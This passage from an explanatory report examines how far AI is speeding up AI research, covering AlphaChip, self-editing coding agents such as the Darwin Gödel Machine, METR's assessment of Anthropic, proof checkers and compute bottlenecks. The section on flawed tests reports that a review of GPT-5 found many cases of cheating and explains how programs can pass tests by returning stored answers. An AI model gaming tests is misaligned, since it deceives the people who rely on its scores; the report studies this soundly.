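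Annealing had the best score and the worst timing, while the human expert had the worst score and the best timing. In a separate test of 30 AlphaChip layouts for another processor, the score was almost unrelated to timing. The score that AlphaChip and annealing both optimized was a poor substitute for the qualities engineers want in a chip.

Annealing scored better than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine tests and produced shorter wires in seven, but AlphaChip had better timing in six. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. The AlphaChip team was right that pre-training matters for at least some large designs, since the pre-trained network handled two on which training from scratch had failed.

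The critics have the stronger evidence on the public designs, but these tests cannot establish how well AlphaChip works on TPUs, because Google has an internal version and its own designs to train on. Google had not fully released the data and code by November 2025, so outsiders cannot check the original claim or the benefit to TPUs.

The same tests suggest how much any layout method could contribute. In each of the nine cases, the best layout used less power than AlphaChip's, by amounts ranging from under 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. On BlackParrot, the human expert's layout would allow a clock about 10 per cent faster. Such gains are worth having in a data centre, but they are small compared with the increase in difficulty that stopped the evolved multipliers.

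### Language models that write hardware code

Layout comes late in chip design, but language models can also help at the start, by writing the description that a synthesizer turns into a circuit. Engineers often write such descriptions in a language called Verilog, and *EvolVE* (2026) applies evolutionary search to Verilog written by language models. This avoids two of the obstacles that evolved circuits faced, because engineers can read the result and put it through the same simulations and timing checks as their own work. AlphaEvolve also edits Verilog, and Novikov and colleagues expected this to make engineers more willing to trust and adopt its suggestions.

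Language models have less material to learn from in chip design than in ordinary software. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an analysis for investors on a Chinese business site, describes data as one of the main barriers, because most real designs stay inside the companies that made them. It also estimates that the industry spends more than $80 billion a year on chip designers, which explains why investors are interested.

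*Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design* (Dina, 2026) reported on a new company in June 2026. That August, the company announced Redwood, a chip design for running AI models. Two people wrote the specification, and the company says its AI system designed and checked everything else in under two weeks. It also says that Redwood outperforms Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Redwood runs AI models on an FPGA, the type of chip that Thompson used, which shows that the logic works. Nobody will know how fast or efficient it is as a chip of its own until a factory makes one. The company has not reported using Redwood to run the AI system that designed it, so as far as we know, Redwood is not being used to design the next chip.

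In *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, Downing (2026) describes a more ambitious design called Frostbite, a general-purpose processor with a new internal organization. In tests before manufacture, it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple processor that runs instructions strictly in order. On the 15 test programs that AI had not tuned for it, the figure was 3.83. A gain that large would help a search a great deal if it carried over to finished chips and to the work that AI systems do, but these tests could not show whether it would do either.

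Ricursive Intelligence, founded by the team behind AlphaChip, explicitly aims to create a loop in which AI improves chips and chips improve AI. Huxiu reports that the company was valued at $4 billion after an early funding round. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents a language model that cost $32 million to develop. A private version of the model powers the company's chip-design software. The public version scored 80.5 per cent on a programming test, slightly ahead of a model almost eight times its size.

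This is an achievement in training language models, but the announcement includes no chip. Ricursive trained the model on Nvidia's hardware. It estimates that changes to the model's design and training data cut the computing needed for a given level of programming ability to as little as one-sixteenth of what the published recipe it started from required. People chose those changes through experiments on smaller models. The company writes that it built the model to "begin closing the loop". To complete that loop once, its software would have to help design a chip that then trains or runs a better version of the model.

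### How long a chip takes

An improved program can go into use as soon as engineers have tested it, but an improved chip must first be manufactured. Huxiu puts the usual time to design a chip at 18 to 24 months and reports that AI is helping to cut this to under a year. OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to get their Jalapeño chip to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* covers Cognichip's promise to reduce months of design work to days.

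Faster chip design cannot shorten the rest of the process. Manufacturing an advanced chip typically takes about three months, followed by packaging, testing and installation. If these stages take six months in all, a chip with a 21-month design phase takes 27 months to reach a data centre. If AI cut the design phase to two weeks, the total would be six and a half months, about four times faster. Even if design took no time, the total would still be six months, or 4.5 times faster. A serious mistake that appeared only in the finished chip could add another manufacturing run.

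This delay can be long even when a company releases chips often. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counted four new TPU systems from Google in a single year. A company can release a chip every three months by having several teams work in parallel, even if each design takes two years. Each chip would still reflect what the company's AI could do when the team was designing it, and it could benefit only unfinished or future designs.

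The largest gain anyone has linked to a future Google chip would also involve a long wait. *Google Frozen chip* (Constantin, 2026) covered a July 2026 report that Google planned to build Gemini directly into a chip, which would make it up to ten times more efficient by 2028. If the circuits fix the model permanently, such a chip could produce suggestions for a system like AlphaEvolve very cheaply. But Google would have to choose the model before manufacturing the chip, and the chip could not train that model's successor.

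## AI systems that rewrite their own code and do AI research

A better chip takes months to reach a data centre, but a program that improves its own code can run the new version at once. The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, is a small system of this kind. It consists of coding agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read and edit files and run commands. The agents can also edit their own code.

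The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system. For example, an extra testing tool might help one language model and confuse another. They therefore let an agent make the change first and then tested the result on programming tasks.

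### Eighty rounds of self-editing

The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. It made its edits with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic. Each of 80 rounds produced one new agent. An outer program picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer. The parent made the change in a copy of its own code. The new agent then took the test, and it joined the archive if it could still edit programs.

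The outer program picked parents at random, with these weights:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the share of test tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of working agents it has produced. An agent that solves half of the tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no offspring and 0.1 after four. One that solves only 20 per cent has a weight of about 0.05 with no offspring. Weak agents therefore rarely become parents, but their chance of being selected is never zero.

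Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on SWE-bench, which involves fixing reported faults in real open-source software, and Polyglot, which involves writing short programs in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent, but on the full Polyglot benchmark it rose only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some shrinkage in the gain is normal when a search selects the highest of many noisy scores. The SWE-bench result may be somewhat inflated for the same reason, since its tasks were also used in selecting the agents.

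A human programmer might have made the same improvements. The agents learned to view selected lines instead of whole files and to replace a single passage instead of overwriting everything. They also began to attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt. The final agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best commercial ones.

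One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly for testing. The researchers estimated that testing an agent on 60 tasks cost $350. About 41 of the 80 new agents worked well enough to take that test, and the other 39 were tested on only ten tasks. At that rate, these tests cost about $16,600 in total, not counting any longer tests of the best agents. The better agents also tended to cost more to run, so testing became more expensive as the search went on.

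### What self-editing added

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
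| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

In the test without recursion, where the first agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. The full system gained 30 points, so letting improved agents make the edits accounts for roughly 11 of them. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the ten-point difference on that benchmark is unlikely to be due to chance.

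Self-editing helped much less when the outer program always chose the best agent as the parent. Two of the winning agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, had scored worse than their own parents, and a search that kept only the latest or best agent could easily have missed that path.

There is also more direct evidence that the agents became better at editing agents. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of new agents still worked, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent did all the editing. Each working agent therefore took about two attempts instead of three. In the terms used earlier for evolved circuits, g was greater than 1, because the product shortened the search for the next one. But the experiment did not show that g exceeded d, the factor by which each further improvement becomes harder to find, so it did not show that progress was speeding up.

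The agents could change only their tools and working methods. The language model stayed the same, and no agent could edit the outer program that selected parents and kept the archive. People had chosen the benchmark and written the instructions for o1. Under this design, an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its language model, but Zhang and colleagues left this for later because training takes so much computing.

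### Other models and other languages

An agent's code can run with a different language model, so the researchers could check whether the gains depended on the model used in the search. They also tested each evolved agent on the other benchmark.

| Where the agent evolved | Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
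| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench transferred well, and much better than Thompson's circuit did between chips. An agent that evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one that evolved on tasks in all the languages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains carry over between models, but the Polyglot agent gained little more than one point with another model.

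That agent had used o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, for its Polyglot tests. Giving the first agent Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead raised its Polyglot score to 32.0 per cent, a higher score than 80 rounds of self-editing had produced with o3-mini. On SWE-bench, however, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer 3.7 did not help the first agent at all, while the evolved agent gained almost ten points. Better tools can therefore increase the benefit of a better model, but they do not always make up for a weaker one.

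### Stronger successors

Later systems changed parts of the design that Zhang and colleagues had fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of a clade, which is an agent together with all its descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This avoids assuming that the agent with the best score will also produce the best descendants. Another system, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

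*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to let agents learn from more than one failure at a time. It can edit an agent after comparing that agent's attempts at several tasks. It can also show an agent how another from a different lineage handled the same task. This resembles crossover, except that a language model reads both attempts instead of splicing them at a random point.

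*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) compares published results on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7 per cent, and the system by Liu and colleagues scored 78.3 per cent and also reached 93.3 per cent on Polyglot. These scores are much higher than those from 2025. But Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much newer language model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gains could come from better self-editing, a better model or both. Researchers would have to run the old and new systems with the same model to find out.

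### When the product helps to make its successor

The companies that train language models also use them to develop the next ones, and so can change the underlying model, which stayed fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A language model can write training code, run experiments and analyse the results for its successor. This is the main difference from evolvable hardware, since an evolved antenna could not help engineers design another antenna.

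Anthropic has published the most figures on this. In June 2026, it reported that its model Claude wrote 80 per cent of its own code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a securities filing that October, Anthropic said that Claude made over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

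Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads required more judgement. The company published it in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which was meant to let the public follow how far AI is building its own successors. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated the AI's part from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone).

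By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The rise since February is too large for a small measurement error to explain. The exact share is less certain, because Claude supplied both the evidence and the ratings, and two versions of one model may make the same mistakes.

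Choosing what to investigate is harder to automate than writing code. In an experiment described by The Next Web, Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the researcher had. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

### Why more code is not the same as faster research

Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half deciding what to test and interpreting results. If an AI writes all the code instantly, the researcher can spend the whole week on the other work and finish twice as many projects. If each project needs as much code as before, total code output also doubles. An eightfold or 45-fold increase must therefore include code that people would not have bothered to write before, or code that does part of the other work. A commenter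 made a similar point under a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Another participant described teams that can now test more product ideas but find good ones only about as often as before.

The news site TokenFeed reported that Anthropic considered an eightfold rise in productivity, based on lines of code, almost certainly too high. In a survey, 130 employees estimated a rise of about fourfold on average, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

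Staff surveys can also be unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey cited there was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how the company had framed the questions. It also noted that people answer such questions inaccurately. In its own survey, published the same month, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (the difference in how long tasks take) and value (what a worker's team or managers would find valuable). A researcher who uses AI to make 20 charts in an hour may have worked ten times faster than before, but if only two of the charts were worth making, the gain in value is much smaller.

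### Trials with software developers

METR's first controlled trial, published in July 2025, measured how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The tools of early 2025 made the developers 19 per cent slower, but afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

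In November, METR (2025) described a larger follow-up with about 40 developers. METR (2026) reported in a progress summary that by February 2026 the results suggested newer tools were speeding developers up. But the method was becoming unreliable because some developers, no longer wanting to risk having to work without AI, stayed out of the trial or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR (2026) concluded that its estimate of the speedup was probably a lower bound. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part.

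The early slowdown is now poor evidence about current tools, but the trial is still a useful warning about self-reports, since the developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped them. None of these trials covered research at an AI laboratory, where developers may have better models and far more computing power, but where an experiment can take days to finish.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

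METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead measured how quickly the models themselves were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

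METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, the models gained as much in one year as they previously would have in almost two.

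Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Anthropic's models were also nearing the maximum score on a growing number of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

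The result depends partly on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could also be explained by one sudden jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out.

Outsiders cannot check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists some of the missing material, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

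The process had other problems. Before METR reached a conclusion, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and other work. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the project and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

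METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, so the speed-up came from people and AI working together. However, Anthropic's staff saw "signs of life" that more independent contributions might come soon.

To double overall progress, AI would have to much more than double the speed of the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra is also at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity. A model's capabilities grow with the computing used to train it and with better methods, which get more out of the same computing. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four without faster growth in computing would require three units from better methods,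 three times as much as before. If methods had contributed two-thirds of the original total, they would need to contribute 2.5 times as much.

Cotra uses a gain of two to three times for this step. Finding better methods takes labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of the desired gain, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because each new method is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The two figures are close, but this is limited support for the estimate, because each step rests on an assumption and staff reports are unreliable.

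Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that only labour increased. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more computing for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses this model of progress in software:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

If labour grows fourfold and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 2.1 times faster. If computing for experiments also grows fourfold, progress becomes four times faster, and the extra computing contributes almost as much as the extra labour. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls to less than half once the growth in computing is taken into account.

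METR's confidence about training does not answer this objection, because experiments use computing too. But Tadepalli's main argument for the growth is that Anthropic had an incentive to buy more computing, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it bought. Whether to include the extra computing also depends on what the share is for. To find out whether AI alone could have produced the speed-up, one should count the extra computing separately. A forecast of a company's progress can reasonably include computing that the company bought because AI had made computing more useful.

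Even a lasting doubling of the rate of progress would not mean that progress keeps accelerating. Cotra notes that ideas become harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new rate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the first stage has proved much stronger than expected. On the second, he argues that a roughly twofold speed-up without a serious shortage of computing contradicts the strictest bottleneck predictions, though a shortage could still slow progress later.

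### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which Cotra summarizes as two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing or other inputs.

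Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

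In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already had. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and does not independently confirm METR's measurement.

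## Which of the old limits still hold for AI systems

How much further AI can speed up AI research depends partly on whether it still faces the technical limits that held back evolved circuits: the resources needed to evaluate candidates, the difficulty of scaling up search, and poor portability. Whether these limits still apply varies with the kind of work.

### Proof checkers as evaluators

Mathematics has the most reliable evaluator. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that confirms that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. It accepts only complete proofs, regardless of who wrote them or whether anybody understands them. The equivalence checkers used on evolved circuits gave the same certainty, but only about whether two circuits computed the same function, while a proof checker can verify proofs of any theorem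 expressible in its language.

AI has advanced very quickly here. In November 2026, a system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean had certified the proof and human experts had also gone through it.

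Checking a formal proof takes little computing, but translating an ordinary proof into formal language could take people years. AI has also made this translation faster. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to translate the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to about 15,000 pages. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

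Ordinary manuscripts still need careful readers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others that day.

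A proof checker can't measure how close a failed proof is to being correct. A SAT solver has the same limit, which is why it could not guide the evolution of a circuit from random gates. But an AI system can divide a proof into smaller statements, check each one separately, and learn early which parts work. Checkers also help train models by reinforcement learning, which needs an automatic way to recognize correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in mathematics and coding to this method. The method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

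People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem they have in mind, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

### Why longer tasks are harder to measure

METR measures progress on software tasks by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

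Even when answers can be checked, tests become more expensive as models improve. METR has to pay skilled people to do a task to find out how long it takes, and the hardest useful tasks now take them days. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated their human times instead of measuring them. The best model in March, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That month METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of older models much less.

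In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the times humans took to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The growth rate is therefore better established than the length of the horizons. The growth rate could still be biased if METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

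Ability can also grow unevenly while the doubling time stays steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needed little improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but much more to raise it tenfold again, to 5 hours.

### Work that only experts can score

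METR also gave models tasks that have no automatic score. In one, the models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. But models are improving at this task. METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while it had rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

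Judging by hand rules out a large search. If an expert needs an hour to assess each design, 1,000 designs take half a working year, and AlphaEvolve typically tries thousands of candidates. Another model could judge the designs instead, but only if its judgement is good enough. METR tested this with philosophical arguments, and the models were worse than people at scoring them.

The same difficulty appears in other sciences. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that making the early stages of research easier moves the bottleneck to later ones such as testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026),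 based on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers, describes validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

AI can still help when it generates more hypotheses than a laboratory can test, because the laboratory can test the most promising ones first. How much it helps depends on how well somebody can pick those out before testing.

### Tests with flaws

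An evaluator that takes little compute to run can also give wrong scores. A program can pass a coding test by recognizing the test inputs and returning stored answers, much as one evolved "oscillator" at Sussex scored well by picking up a radio signal. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which another AI system reviewed the model's reasoning. The review found it unlikely that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming, but also detected many cases of cheating.

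Even a rare exploit matters in a search, because the search keeps whatever scores highest. Suppose one candidate program in 1,000 exploits a flaw and gets a perfect score. Someone who asks for a single program has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting one that exploits the flaw. A search that tries 1,000 candidates has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of finding at least one, and will select it over any legitimate program with a less than perfect score. If one candidate in 100 exploits the flaw, the same search is almost certain to find one.

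Testing the winner on new cases catches some of these fakes. Google's researchers did this by holding back half of their matrix shapes. This does not help if the new cases have the same flaw as the original ones.

The effort of evaluating results has almost stopped being a limit in formal mathematics. It is a much weaker limit for software with thorough tests, though people have to keep repairing and extending the tests. It still limits work that experts have to judge one piece at a time, including decisions about what AI researchers should investigate next.

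### How learned knowledge shortens a search

Of the old limits, the number of trials a search needs is the one that language models have changed most. Suppose a solution requires 50 correct choices in a row, with ten options for each, and only a complete solution earns any score. A blind search needs about 10^50 trials. A model that has learned enough from earlier work to make each choice correctly 80 per cent of the time needs an average of 1.25^50, or about 70,000.

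The number of trials still grows exponentially with the number of choices, though much more slowly than before. Another 50 choices would multiply it by 70,000 again. If an evaluator can also check each choice separately, the total falls to 50 × 1.25, or about 63 trials, and grows only in proportion to the length of the solution. This is why dividing a proof into small statements helps. Real choices are not independent, but the example shows why knowledge and a good evaluator are so effective together.

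The knowledge helps most where people have solved similar problems. If the model's accuracy on each choice fell from 80 to 50 per cent, getting all 50 choices right would take about 10^15 trials. Accuracy may fall like this for research ideas with no close precedent, where people seem to have kept an advantage for longer. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They still criticized the agents' research judgement, but one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

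### Whether more labour can replace experiments

Fewer trials do not help much if each one becomes more expensive. Many ideas for improving a language model have to go through a training experiment, and if the experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model, its cost rises with every generation. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. In Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the two inputs are research labour, L, and computing for research, K. Together they produce a total research effort, F:

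F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight of computing. When σ is above 1, labour can replace computing fairly easily. When σ is close to 0, each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, and extra labour is useless without more computing. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). If the two inputs have equal weight and computing stays fixed, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows.

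| Elasticity (σ) | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | about 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labour could more than double the effort. Algorithms then improve at a rate of:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ shows whether further improvements of a given percentage get easier to find (above 1) or harder (below 1), and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Whitfill and Wu consider a case in which AI can do all the research labour and the amount of computing stays the same. If σ is above 1, progress would accelerate without limit only if φ + λ is greater than 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, φ alone has to be greater than 1. They find this implausible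 because progress could then accelerate without limit even with a constant number of human researchers.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which means that computing and researchers can easily replace each other.

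Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest models. Models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. On this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

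The data are too limited to show which assumption is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, as a news report had suggested for OpenAI in 2024. That ratio makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company and year, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

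Later models differ in whether they include experiments as a limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes computing for experiments as one possible bottleneck, along with human labour, training data, and the computing needed to train and run AI models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) deliberately leaves experiments out and examines only when AI labour can replace human labour. It separates two effects of better technology, which gets more AI labour from the same computing and leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. If the second effect cuts the human share of a project from a fifth to a tenth, for example, the greatest possible speed-up rises from five times to ten.

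Tadepalli's formula for progress at Anthropic corresponds to an elasticity of 1, between the two estimates, but the acceleration there does not show which value is right. Mowshowitz writes that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. In the table, however, ten times the labour gives a 1.8-fold increase with an elasticity of 0.5, where the ceiling is 2, and a 3.2-fold increase with an elasticity of 1, where there is no ceiling. Estimates of how much labour AI has added at Anthropic are far too rough to distinguish these cases, and the company may have added computing as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the company's staff were producing more code and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as those measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

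The difficulty of scaling up search limits AI systems much less than it limited evolved circuits when a model has learned from similar problems and can test its ideas with little computation. Computing power may still limit improvements that researchers can confirm only by training large models, but published estimates don't settle whether it does.

### From small models to large ones

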